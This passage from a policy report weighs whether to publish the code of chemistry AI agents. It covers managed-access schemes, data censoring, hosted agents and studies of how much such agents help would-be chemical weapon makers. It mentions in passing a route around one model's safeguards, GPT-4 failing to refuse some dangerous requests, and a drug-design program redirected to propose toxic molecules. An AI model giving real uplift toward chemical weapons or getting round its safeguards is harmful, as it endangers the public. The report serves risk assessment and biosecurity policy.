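*Nature* and DeepMind explained the missing code differently. Magdalena Skipper, the journal's editor-in-chief, told Retraction Watch that editors consider many factors in such decisions, including biosecurity (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024). But John Jumper, a senior member of the AlphaFold team, reportedly said DeepMind had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the scientific benefits far outweighed the marginal biosecurity risks.

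DeepMind's stated reason was commercial. Undark's *Why AlphaFold 3 Needs to Be Open Source* quotes Pushmeet Kohli, a DeepMind vice president, as saying the company had to balance scientific access against Isomorphic's "ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". The developers thought the security risk was small, so the dispute offers little guidance on whether to release dangerous code. Like the Coscientist case, though, it shows why developers who withhold code for safety should explain the danger themselves.

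#### How the dispute ended

The protest worked quickly. After more than 500 people had signed the letter, DeepMind and Isomorphic promised to release the model for academic use within six months. The number of signatures passed 1,000 by the end of May. On 11 November 2024, Isomorphic Labs announced that the code and weights were available to academics. (Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and the code cannot make predictions without them.)

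The release of *AlphaFold 3* was still only partial. Anyone can download the code under a non-commercial licence, but researchers must apply to Google for the weights. The request form says that Google grants access at its sole discretion and only for non-commercial use. University of Florida Research Computing warns its users that the downloaded version may not always match the website's results. Nobody outside the company could have investigated this difference before the release.

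Companies had to wait longer for a version they could use. AlQuraishi's consortium launched OpenFold3, an open reconstruction that permits commercial use, on 28 October 2025, almost 18 months after the *Nature* paper. OpenFold3 still differs from the original in some ways. Woody Sherman, who chairs the OpenFold executive committee, told Science News that the original developers had used small technical tricks that appear in neither the code nor the supplementary information.

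Unlike the simple harness of a chemistry agent such as Coscientist, AlphaFold 3 is a large trained model that took specialists many months to imitate. Withholding such a model would delay a misuser much longer than withholding a harness, but it would also hinder science more.

Open versions also protect a field when the original developer moves on. By August 2026 DeepMind had dissolved its AlphaFold team. John Moult, who co-founded the main competition for protein-structure prediction, told Scientific American that he did not expect the breakup to do serious harm, "because other people are now doing it, too" (*DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*).

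The protest did not make the developers more open about their later work. In 2026 Isomorphic announced a more powerful model for drug discovery and kept it proprietary. Scientific American's *'An AlphaFold 4'* reported that scientists developing open-source tools could only guess how to achieve similar results. Pressure from scientists and journals can get the code behind a published paper released, but it has much less effect on a company willing to go without publishing.

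## The case for limited access and partial disclosure

The AlphaFold 3 dispute ended in a compromise that lets anyone download the code but requires researchers to apply for the weights. Advocates of limited access want developers to plan such arrangements from the start. They think developers can share more of their work with some people than with others, rather than having to either publish or withhold it.

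*Beyond the binary*, a report on open-weight models by the European think tank CFG, argues that developers should open a model only as far as they can demonstrate its safety. A model would stay closed until there is credible evidence that its developer can control the risks. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, instead makes openness the default. It proposes that governments and research funders restrict a narrow set of pathogen data, keep almost all other data open, and reassess the restrictions regularly.

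Both proposals fall between publishing everything and publishing nothing, but they would treat a typical chemistry agent differently. CFG's rule would have required the ChemCrow team to demonstrate safety before releasing its code, while under the other rule the code would be public unless someone could identify a dangerous part.

### Access by application: the IBBIS scheme

The most fully developed example comes from biology. Companies that make custom DNA screen orders for sequences linked to dangerous toxins and pathogens. In late 2023, researchers at Microsoft and partner organisations began a confidential project to test this screening. In tests run only on computers, they found that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that the screening missed. The team helped the companies fix the problem and delayed publication until the fixes were in wide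 use. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues then published the study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, in *Science* on 2 October 2025.

The team still had to decide what to do with data and code that could help someone evade screening. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, an account by the company's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, the team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed. Some wanted full transparency so that others could reproduce and extend the work, while others wanted restraint. The team settled on a scheme run by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. It works as follows:

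1. The team sorts the material into tiers by hazard. The lowest tier contains low-risk summaries, sensitive technical data come higher, and critical software is at the top.
2. A researcher who wants access tells IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use.
3. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request and approves only legitimate scientists doing relevant research.
4. The successful applicant signs a usage agreement, which includes a promise not to disclose the material.
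5. IBBIS provides the data or code.

Under the scheme, IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work permanently. The editors of *Science* accepted these arrangements in place of open code, which Horvitz believes was a first for a leading journal.

This gives later readers who doubt the results somewhere to apply for access. Coscientist's readers have no such option, although its team let reviewers try the agent before publication. The declassification rule also prevents the material from staying restricted merely because nobody has reconsidered it.

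It is less clear how well the scheme works in practice. Horvitz's account appeared four days after the paper and has no figures on applications, refusals or waiting times. Carter and Butchello's case studies in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) describe some of the likely costs. One unnamed organisation, whose project closely resembles the IBBIS one, expected to spend staff time checking each applicant and to pay legal fees for usage agreements and export-control advice.

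Horvitz offers the scheme as a model for other fields, including chemistry. The *Science* study was easier to manage than a chemistry agent would be. Its danger lay in a specific weakness that DNA companies could fix before publication, whereas no single fix would make a general chemistry agent safe. Only a fairly small group, mainly screening specialists, needed the restricted material. A useful chemistry agent could attract thousands of chemists, as ASKCOS has, and a committee could not examine each one's plans.

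### The NTI framework and chemistry agents

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, after interviewing developers, funders and biosecurity experts. The framework sorts AI tools trained on biological data into four risk levels. A tool's level determines who may have a full copy and who may use it on the host's servers through an API, an interface that lets other programs send it requests.

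| Risk level | Who may have a full copy | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable users with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Users who also have a reason to need the tool | Identifiable users with a relevant affiliation |
| 4, high | Users with a specific project that requires the tool | Users who also have a reason to need the tool |

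From level 2 upwards, hosting a tool lowers the entry requirement by one level. The checks become stricter as the requirement rises. A user who only has to be identifiable needs a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. A user who must also give a reason can expect a video call or a request for government identification, and a check that they belong to the scientific community. If access requires a specific project, the developer looks at grant documents or contacts a colleague who knows the plans.

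Developers assign a level based on how much the tool could assist misuse. Carter and Butchello name three factors that can raise the level: new experimental data, the ability to produce designs unlike anything known, and usefulness across many organisms. For example, a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments would be at level 4. A general protein model without experimental validation would be at level 2.

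The hosted column is the easiest to apply to chemistry, because a developer can host any kind of agent and the identity checks don't depend on the science. The rule about robots also applies. Carter and Butchello designed their checks for tools that exist only on computers, and they warn that tools connected to laboratory robotics may need more oversight. In one of their case studies, a US national laboratory requires outside users of its combined AI and experimental systems to work on site under direct supervision. A chemistry agent that can operate a robot should therefore face stricter checks than the same agent without one.

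The rules for full copies transfer less well because the framework assumes that the valuable part of a tool is hard to reproduce. For a biological model, that part is usually the weights, and someone who has only the code would still need the training data and enough computing power to train the model. A chemistry agent's harness needs no training, so experts can rebuild one quickly. A committee that spent weeks reviewing applications for the code might therefore delay honest chemists longer than a skilled misuser.

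The factors that raise the risk level also need changing. Almost every chemistry agent would count as widely useful, whatever its developer has added, because its base model will attempt a question on any subject. For chemistry, it would be better to base the level on which parts of the agent account for its marginal risk. These might be unpublished reaction results, a specially trained prediction model, or the logs of a misuse test. A chemistry team could most easily justify an application process for these parts. The ordinary code that passes messages between a model and a search engine would belong at level 1.

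### Censoring the data

A developer can also limit what a tool learns. *Censoring Chemical Data to Mitigate Dual Use Risk* (Campbell, Herington and White, 2023) proposes spoiling the dangerous part of chemical datasets before publishing them. White also helped develop ChemCrow, and the paper cites the ChemCrow and Coscientist preprints among its evidence that GPT-4 can assist with dangerous synthesis.

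The proposal concerns models that predict the properties of molecules. Researchers train such a model on molecules with a measured property, such as toxicity, and then use it to estimate that property for untested molecules. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed the danger by using their own drug-discovery model to design toxic molecules. It generated 40,000 candidates in under six hours, though the team did not make or test any of them.

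The method begins by marking a sensitive region of the dataset, for example all molecules above a chosen level of toxicity. The data's owner leaves the other entries alone and adds random errors, or noise, to the sensitive ones. If *y* is the true value for a molecule and *f(x)* is the trained model's prediction from the molecule's description *x*, the aim is:

average of (*f(x)* − *y*)² for sensitive molecules ≫ average of (*f(x)* − *y*)² for all others

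The model should make much larger errors on dangerous molecules than on harmless ones. The owner can add the noise to the measured values or to the descriptions of the molecules. Errors in the measured values tend to cancel out over many entries, so they make the model's predictions less stable without pushing them consistently in one direction. Errors in the descriptions weaken the apparent connection between a molecule's structure and its property, so the model's predictions for molecules with extreme values are too close to the average.

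Campbell and colleagues tested this on a simple curve, a small neural network with artificial data, and a network trained on real measurements of how strongly molecules prefer octanol, an oily alcohol, to water. For the real molecules, they added noise to the descriptions by replacing each sensitive molecule with a similar one. They repeated the test with four boundaries between sensitive and harmless data.

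Campbell and colleagues found that adding noise to the descriptions raised the error mainly where they wanted it. Adding noise only to the measured values was not enough, and with the real molecules it had very little effect unless much of the dataset counted as sensitive. Deleting the sensitive entries worked about as well as adding noise to the descriptions, but the strength of its effect can't be adjusted, and in the curve test it also made predictions less stable for the harmless data. How much accuracy honest users lose depends on the method and the boundary, and Campbell and colleagues plot the loss separately for each case instead of giving one overall figure.

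These results show that the method can work in principle, but none of the tests used toxicity data, where a loss of accuracy could be more serious. A drug developer needs accurate predictions for highly toxic molecules to avoid them, and a model trained on censored data might rate a very poisonous compound as only moderately harmful. Campbell and colleagues recognise that accurate toxicity prediction helps to prevent accidental harm. One solution would be to publish the censored dataset and give the original to approved applicants, as IBBIS does with its sensitive data.

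The method has a narrow use for chemistry agents. It could make a toxicity-prediction tool safer to include in a public agent, provided the underlying measurements were new. It would not protect measurements that are already public, or prevent an agent from finding published procedures through a web search. Campbell and colleagues also do not expect it to stop governments, which can produce their own data. They aim to stop individuals and small groups with limited resources, who are also the most likely to benefit from a ready-made agent.

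### Hosted agents

A developer who hosts an agent does not have to trust users to keep its code secret, and users cannot remove the screening of their requests. Several people interviewed by Carter and Butchello said that even a simple count of each user's queries can reveal unusual activity. The developer can then ask the user for an explanation, refuse to answer the queries or close the account.

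Hosting can also make an agent available to people who could not install it themselves, which is why Carter and Butchello distinguish a tool's openness from its accessibility. Developers can combine hosting with a weaker public version. For example, the company EvolutionaryScale offers its biological model ESM3 through an API and publishes a smaller version for academic research. The Coscientist team also published a simpler implementation, but ESM3's users can work with the stronger model too.

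FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, reportedly built its hosted chemistry agent Phoenix on ChemCrow. If so, Phoenix is an example of hosted access but not of withholding, because anyone FutureHouse turns away can still use ChemCrow's public code. Hosting such an agent makes it easier to use, and can reduce misuse only to the extent that the hosted version contains something the public one lacks.

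A more restrictive arrangement gives users only results. One US national laboratory in the NTI case studies has a detailed model of how epidemics would spread across the country. Federal agencies describe a scenario, the laboratory runs the model, and its experts explain the results in briefings. A chemistry team could handle its most sensitive tools this way, but only for a few users. The laboratory's model needs so much computing power that this already limits how many requests it can handle, and the group says that keeping the model closed has limited where it can publish.

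Hosting also has drawbacks for users. The host can see what they are working on, which may be unacceptable to a company with an unpatented drug candidate. Some scientists may hesitate to identify themselves. One person told Carter and Butchello that researchers might fear funding cuts or intimidation if others learned what they were studying. The monitoring is also immature, and Carter and Butchello say it needs investment before it can reliably catch serious risks without obstructing legitimate work.

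### Leaks and rebuilt copies

An approved user can leak code, and a harness is small enough to copy in seconds. Carter and Butchello recommend licences that forbid any further sharing of tools at levels 3 and 4, preferably with a signature instead of a click on a web page. They also suggest protected servers where approved users can use a tool but not download it. A signed agreement should deter scientists who could lose their careers, but if the code leaks anyway, managed access will only have delayed its spread.

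A delay can still be valuable if someone uses the time. In the *Science* study, DNA companies used the delay to fix their screening. A chemistry team that restricts its code should likewise be able to say what it expects to improve during that time, such as the base model's safeguards or the checks at cloud laboratories.

Other developers can also make the restrictions pointless. Adam Gleave, who heads the AI safety research firm FAR.AI, said in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market." CFG observes that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, and therefore calls for common standards. No such standard exists for chemistry agents. A team that is the only one to restrict its code will mostly stop people who don't know of an alternative or cannot build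 one.

### Wrong decisions and unequal access

Gatekeepers will approve some dangerous applicants and refuse some honest ones. Suppose that 10,000 people apply for an agent's code and 10 of them intend harm. A committee that refuses 90% of the dangerous applicants and 5% of the others would stop nine misusers and turn away about 500 honest researchers. These figures are invented, but the imbalance will arise whenever misusers are rare. It may be worth accepting for material that could help kill many people and is hard to obtain elsewhere, but it is much harder to defend for a harness that the refused misusers could rebuild.

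Some researchers would be more likely than others to be wrongly refused. Carter and Butchello report that measures of legitimacy tend to favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. A chemist at a small company in Lagos may have no publications and an unfamiliar email domain but still have a good reason to use the agent. Several interviewees wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person to assess the information instead of an automated check. Human review is fairer to unusual applicants but costs more and takes longer.

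Who controls access also matters. Some foreign scientists might not want to depend on a platform run by the US government. An academic team could run its own scheme, but many university groups lack the staff to check users year after year, and the students who built the tool eventually leave. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for shared platforms, and one participant in their project suggested that journals could provide them. The IBBIS endowment solves this problem, but only for one set of files from one paper.

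### Dependence on the host

A host can withdraw a service that researchers rely on. In June 2026, US officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down two of its models, Fable and Mythos, as Axios reported. Amazon had warned the government about a way around Fable's safeguards that could expose its cybersecurity capabilities. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic took both models offline. At least two weeks later, on 29 June, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) still reported only that Fable 5 "could return soon". A chemistry agent that ran on Fable would have stopped working too, although the concern was about cybersecurity.

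A host can also harm research while the service is running. That same month, Dent (2026) reported in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* that Anthropic had reversed one of its policies. The reversal suggests that complaints can correct a host's mistakes, but scientists whose experiments depended on the service would already have lost time.

People who have an agent's code can switch it to another base model, but users of a hosted agent have to wait for the host to do it. A developer who chooses hosting for safety could reduce this problem by supporting several base models, announcing changes in advance and arranging for another organisation to take over if necessary. Large companies can do this, but a university group with two doctoral students probably can't, and its hosted agent may disappear when they graduate.

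## How much an agent's code would add to a misuser's abilities

Limiting access to the code slows down honest chemists, so it is worthwhile only if the code would noticeably help someone who meant harm. Researchers call this extra help uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as the increase in what a non-expert can plan or carry out with a model's help, compared with public tools alone. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The Coscientist team feared that its agent might give dangerous people a lot of uplift, while the ChemCrow team came to think that its agent gave very little.

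The teams could disagree partly because how much an agent's code adds depends on what it is compared with. An agent may do far better than its base model but no better than a copy that somebody else could assemble from public parts. Even an excellent agent mostly produces written plans, and turning a plan into a substance takes skills and materials that don't come with the code. Researchers have measured the benefit of tools many times, but they have hardly studied how long it takes to rebuild an agent or what people could make with its help.

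### What tools add to a base model

The first direct comparison of an agent with its underlying model is now mostly of historical interest. Bran and colleagues gave 14 tasks to ChemCrow and to GPT-4 alone, which was told to act as an expert chemist but could not search the web. Four expert chemists judged the answers on the correctness of the chemistry, the quality of the reasoning and how fully they completed the task. They rated the reasoning about equally, as one would expect, since both systems run on GPT-4. They preferred ChemCrow's more accurate answers most clearly on the harder tasks. GPT-4 alone did better only on easy tasks that it could answer almost entirely from memory, such as how to make the painkiller paracetamol.

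This suggests that tools matter least when the information is already easy to find. But the test was small, and ChemCrow's developers helped design the tasks. They also told the agent to rely on its tools over the model's training, which may have worsened its performance on the easy tasks.

A larger test by another group gave a more mixed result. *ChemToolAgent* (Yu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) extended ChemCrow into an agent with 29 tools, 16 of them new, and compared it with its base models on 700 specialised tasks and 386 exam-style questions. The tools greatly improved performance on the specialised tasks. With GPT-4o as the base model, for example, the agent correctly predicted the product of a reaction in 78% of cases, against 12% for the model alone. On most sets of exam questions, however, the agent did worse than the same model without tools.

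Yu and colleagues examined the mistakes the agent made when running on GPT-4o, with help from a chemistry expert. On a set of school and college questions, over 90% were reasoning errors, usually a small slip partway through a sound approach. They suspect that choosing tools and interpreting their output distracts the model from the question. On the specialised tasks, more than 99% of the errors came from the tools. The agent was about as good at these tasks as the prediction programs it used, so better code connecting the model to them would hardly have helped.

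Base models have meanwhile become very good at answering chemistry questions. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (Mirza, Alampara and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 19 chemists on a varied set of 236 questions. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored almost twice as high as the best chemist, although the chemists could use web search and other tools for some of the questions. The models still lacked many specific facts, and an agent that searched the scientific literature did not solve this problem. Mirza and colleagues think this is because the facts are in specialised databases, which the chemists had consulted.

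In the most recent comparisons, stronger models relied more on tools than weaker ones did for work that involves calculation or specialised software. In *Crucible*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 75 chemistry tools and 1,078 tasks from across chemical research, including molecular design, synthesis planning and the interpretation of measurements. Without any tools, every model's score fell to about half or less, and the better models generally lost the most.

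| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a reaction's product (Yu and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 12% | 78% |
| Working backwards from a product (Yu and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 0% | 42% |
| School and college questions (Yu and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 80.5% | 71.0% |
| Graduate questions (Yu and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 40.5% | 33.8% |
| Crucible tasks, highest-scoring model (Liu, Li and colleagues) | GLM-5.3 | 23.9% | 54.5% |
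| Crucible tasks, lowest-scoring model (Liu, Li and colleagues) | Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 14.8% | 30.2% |

The Crucible test did not include the strongest hosted models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but a narrower benchmark, *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), covered some recent hosted models. It measures how well agents use a program that simulates water chemistry. Access to the program raised GPT-5.1's score by 15.0 percentage points, GPT-5.2's by 19.5 and GPT-5.4's by 37.5. Access lowered the score of a weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, by 17.0 points, because the model often failed to answer.

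Stronger models have therefore made tools less important for general knowledge and more useful for exact work. A model can describe from memory how chemists make paracetamol, but it needs software to calculate a reaction's energy reliably, and more capable models are better at choosing and setting up the right calculation. Both of these newer tests probably exaggerate how much tools help in practice, because their designers built the tasks around the software. In Crucible's optimisation tasks, for example, an agent scores zero unless it has tested its answer with the tools provided, so a model without tools could not score.

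The gains also come from harmless tasks, so the jump from 12% to 78% does not measure uplift for a misuser. A misuser might want a substance that chemists documented long ago, and would then have little need for predictions.

### How hard it is to rebuild an agent

Withholding an agent's code keeps back only the harness and whatever else the team made itself. The base model and the tools other people have published are as available as before. The way to measure how much this protects anyone is to compare the agent with the same model and tools in somebody else's harness.

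Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) made almost exactly this comparison in *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning*, while testing their own agent. They ran Claude Opus 4.7 in ChemCrow and in ReAct, a plain published loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. Both versions had the tools they needed. ChemCrow answered 89.6% of the simpler questions correctly and ReAct 90.9%. On questions that needed a chain of two to seven tool calls, ChemCrow scored 73.5% and ReAct 72.8%. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in place of Claude, ChemCrow did clearly worse on the chained questions, scoring 35.5% against ReAct's 46.8%.

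ChemCrow's harness added nothing noticeable to a strong 2026 model that already had suitable tools. This is not very surprising, since ChemCrow uses a version of the ReAct loop and its developers wrote the prompts for GPT-4. The result may not hold for every harness. It also covers only the quality of answers to harmless questions, and a harness can affect whether a model refuses harmful ones.

The design of such agents is also public. Li and colleagues' survey describes a standard set of components, including how an agent represents molecules, remembers earlier results and corrects its plans. Sets of ready-made tools have also grown quickly. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) describes an earlier agent, CheMatAgent, with 137 chemistry tools. The 75 tools in Crucible use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software, so any agent framework that supports the standard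 can call them without changes. Liu, Li and colleagues ran all 14 models in a simple loop, without a separate planner or additional agents, and the models still scored up to 54.5% of the available credit.

No published study appears to have measured how long it takes to rebuild a chemistry agent from a paper's description with a current coding model. The available evidence is indirect. Boiko built a prototype of Coscientist in one day, but he was an expert working on his own idea. Liu, Li and colleagues used Claude to help write and debug Crucible, which is larger than most harnesses, but they do not report how much time this saved. A competent programmer could probably assemble an ordinary harness in days, though no experiment has confirmed this estimate.

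Yu and colleagues' agent is limited evidence that agents are easy to rebuild from a description, because they had ChemCrow's public code to start from. They improved six of its tools and built many more, and their version did much better than ChemCrow on most of the tasks they report. Their work shows how much other researchers can do with released code, so a developer who releases a mediocre agent should expect someone to publish a better one based on it.

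Some parts of an agent, such as a specially trained model, are much harder to copy. The agent that Liu, Jia and colleagues built runs on a small model with 8 billion parameters. Two rounds of training in using chemistry tools raised the model's accuracy on the simpler questions from 23.3% to 91.8%, slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.7's in the plain loop. The training required eight specialised graphics processors, a stronger model to generate examples, and checks to discard the bad ones.

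As with AlphaFold 3, releasing the trained model would give users far more than releasing prompts and tool connections. Users would also no longer depend on a hosted model.

### From a written plan to a finished substance

The most famous experiment on AI and chemical weapons stopped well before this stage. In 2021 the organisers of an arms-control conference invited speakers from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* explains that speakers at the conference often feel encouraged to consider how others might misuse their work. The company's program, MegaSyn, proposed new drug molecules and normally marked down any that looked toxic. For the conference, the company's team made the program favour toxicity instead, and it proposed 40,000 candidate toxic molecules in under six hours.

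According to Campbell and colleagues, the results included the nerve agent VX and new compounds that the program predicted to be even more toxic. Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues (2022) published the results as a warning in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, and they caused considerable alarm.

The 40,000 molecules are only predictions. Nobody made them, so nobody knows how many would be stable, how many a chemist could make, or how many would be as toxic as the program predicted. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug discovery, rightly says that the danger the experiment showed is how easily someone can redirect a drug-design program, whatever the properties of the molecules it proposed.

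In a quick, sceptical reply, *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) pointed out that the world already has plenty of chemical warfare agents. If a shortage of designs had been preventing attacks, MegaSyn would have been a disaster. But people have long known how to design such weapons, so something else must be preventing most attacks.

Several practical barriers are more likely explanations, including the need for hands-on skill. Chemists rely heavily on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find difficult to put into words. *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025) gives examples such as troubleshooting a procedure and anticipating problems from past experience. Chemists usually pass this knowledge on in person, and textbooks and datasets contain little of it, so a language model may not have learned it.

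Materials and equipment are another obstacle. Governments control the sale of many chemicals that could go into a weapon, and suppliers may ask who wants them and why. The work also needs a suitable laboratory, which is hard for an outsider to obtain, and a person who improvises may be injured or killed. Every purchase and every helper gives the authorities another chance to discover the plan. Someone who makes a toxic substance still has to store it safely and use it effectively, and a synthesis planner does not help with either.

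The security researcher Margaret Kosal, quoted in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, describes a "huge gap" between predicting a molecule with desirable properties and making it, confirming its structure and measuring how it behaves. She adds that known toxic chemicals are already difficult to make and handle, and that substances nobody has studied before are even harder. MegaSyn's most novel results might therefore have been the least useful to an attacker.

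The same gap appears in harmless chemistry. In one project, ChemCrow helped people search for a new coloured compound that would absorb light most strongly at 369 nanometres. The compound they made absorbed most strongly at 336 nanometres, close enough to count as a success but not what the model had predicted. Models also overestimate how well reactions will work. In the Crucible tests, GLM-5.3 predicted a yield of 80% for a reaction that had yielded 0.5%. For reactions with yields below 20%, only one of 140 predictions from the 14 models came within 10 percentage points of the true figure.

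An experienced chemist might notice such a mistake or recover when the reaction failed, but a beginner probably could not. This protection is weaker for a well-known substance with a published procedure, because nobody has to predict whether the reaction will work.

Laboratory robots could eventually make up for some of the skill a misuser lacks, as ChemCrow's syntheses on IBM's platform suggest. But releasing an agent's code would not give a misuser a robot, and even the project by OpenAI and Molecule.one needed people for some of the hands-on work.

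### What studies of uplift have found

The simplest test of a model's dangerous chemical knowledge is an exam. Developers often use WMDP-Chem, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry on which random guessing would score 25%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives a baseline of 43.3% for human experts and reports that every frontier model it covers did significantly better. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on a newer model, the models compared scored between 58.6% and 78.2%.

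These scores show that many models have the knowledge, but the Beam report acknowledges that they cannot show that a model helps anyone make a weapon. They also help little in deciding whether to release a harness, because a harness does not change what its base model has learned.

Developers now judge uplift to be a more serious concern than they once did. Alampara and colleagues summarise evaluations from 2025 and earlier, in which both OpenAI and Anthropic concluded that physical and practical barriers limited their models' usefulness for biological weapons. Even so, OpenAI's Deep Research, which could search and read sources over many steps, had become modestly better at troubleshooting and supplying tacit knowledge.

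By 2026 Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5 as having "CB-1 capabilities", a category that covers known chemical and biological weapons. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of one of the company's assessments, explains that this means Anthropic treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds who want to create, obtain and deploy such weapons. Anthropic considers a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, to offer limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop these weapons, but says it is uncertain about this.

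If Anthropic is right about its stronger models, much of the danger from an agent that runs on one comes from the base model. But the CB-1 category combines chemical and biological weapons, and much of the evidence behind it appears to be biological. The contents page of the safety report on Claude Mythos Preview lists two uplift trials, one on virology and one on a catastrophic biological scenario, and only a short section on chemical risk. Anthropic may have good reasons to be cautious about chemistry too, but the category does not show how much a model would help with a chemical weapon.

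The best direct evidence comes from the study by Gupta and colleagues, researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. They recruited 527 people to write plans for imaginary attacks, and 137 of them worked on chemical scenarios. These participants had taken at least one college-level chemistry course but had not completed a degree in the subject. The team divided them into three groups:

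- 47 people planned with an ordinary search engine and no model;
- 45 people planned with a model from the start;
- 45 people planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise their plans on the second.

Experts then scored the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. Technical experts assessed the science, and specialists in terrorism and security assessed the operational side, such as the chance that the authorities would stop the attack. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring scale. It also had to appear both in plans people wrote with the model and in plans they revised with it.

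The chemical plans did not meet this standard, and experts found no improvement in their technical quality. But the model improved the operational side of plans participants had already written, and this effect came close to the threshold. Only the radiological scenarios showed material uplift, and the developer added safeguards before release.

In the same study, experts rated 69% of the chemical plans that people made with the model as equal to expert work or better. Gupta and colleagues calculated this figure only for plans that involved the model, so it does not show how many plans would have reached the same level without it. Good instructions also do not ensure success. Across the expert groups, the lowest average estimate of the chance that an attacker could deliver the weapon was 11%.

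These results do not prove that chemical uplift is negligible. With about 45 people in each group and a strict correction for multiple comparisons, the study could easily have missed a small effect. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the experts had to guess how well each would work. The study also used a general assistant, so it did not test whether a chemistry agent's specialised tools would have helped participants more.

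Perhaps most important, Gupta and colleagues excluded people with more than basic training. A graduate chemist might have gained less, because they already knew the science, or more, because they could make better use of good advice. The study doesn't show which, and neither do the benchmarks, which did not measure what people could do with an agent's help.

Earlier controlled trials mostly concerned biology. RAND, a US research organisation, found no significant difference in the quality of plans for biological attacks between teams that had only the internet and teams that also had a language model. The trial involved only 15 teams and used models from summer 2023, so it is weak evidence about today's models even within biology.

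Biological results may not apply to chemistry. Growing an organism and making a chemical require different skills. A pathogen can also multiply, whereas a chemist has to make the whole quantity, so materials and equipment matter more in chemical production. Help that removes an important obstacle in one field might make little difference in the other. The gap between the chemical and radiological results, which came from the same model and similar scoring, is another reason to test each field separately.

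### Why people disagree about small gains

Campbell and colleagues describe misuse as a chain of barriers. A person who intends harm has to choose a method, find or design a substance, make it and use it, and may fail at any of these points. Written as a simple product, the chain looks like this:

chance of harm = chance of a workable plan × chance of obtaining what it requires × chance of making the substance × chance of using it successfully

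Each factor assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose an agent doubles the chance of a workable plan from 20% to 40%, and the other three factors multiply to 1 in 1,000. The chance that an attempt succeeds then rises from 2 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000. These numbers are invented, but they show how people can accept the same evidence and reach different conclusions, depending on whether they focus on the doubling of the danger or on the fact that almost every attempt still fails.

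The case for greater concern is strongest if an agent helps at several points. If it improved each of the four factors by only a fifth, the overall chance would slightly more than double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). A study designed to detect a large improvement at any single step might miss all four. Easier planning could also tempt more people to try, which the formula doesn't capture because it covers only one attempt.

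Alampara and colleagues take this possibility seriously even though they think practical barriers still keep the risk down. They write that models that make weapons slightly easier to develop "risk acting as force multipliers for malicious actors". They also cite a test in which people found ways around some of the real-world checks. It would therefore be unwise to assume the later barriers will always hold.

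In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin and released it in the Tokyo subway. Campbell and colleagues use the cult as an example of a committed group with some knowledge and moderate resources. Such a group can overcome the practical barriers, and might benefit if an AI agent saved it time or prevented a mistake. But Aum Shinrikyo made sarin without a language model, so its example does not show that planning software would have made a decisive difference.

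The more reassuring reading depends on the argument already made for ChemCrow, that novices cannot carry out a plan and experienced chemists hardly need help making one. Under the formula, if a chemist already has a 95% chance of producing a workable plan, even a perfect agent can raise the overall chance of success by only about 5%.

As of late 2026, the evidence better supports the view that an ordinary harness would add little to a misuser's abilities. ChemCrow's harness added almost nothing to a strong model with the same tools, and the one large study of chemical planning found no technical uplift even from the model itself. There is least evidence about people with laboratory training and moderate resources, who are also the most likely to get past the later barriers.

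This reassurance does not apply to an agent that includes a specially trained model, unpublished data on toxic compounds or control of laboratory equipment. Someone with the same base model and public tools would lack these, and control of equipment in particular could help with production, where most beginners would otherwise fail.

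## Whether safety checks still work after the code is released

An agent that adds little to its base model's abilities could still be risky to publish if running the model through the agent's code weakens safeguards against misuse. GPT-4's refusals failed to stop some of the 11 dangerous requests in the Coscientist team's test, while the ChemCrow team wrote safety checks into its own agent.

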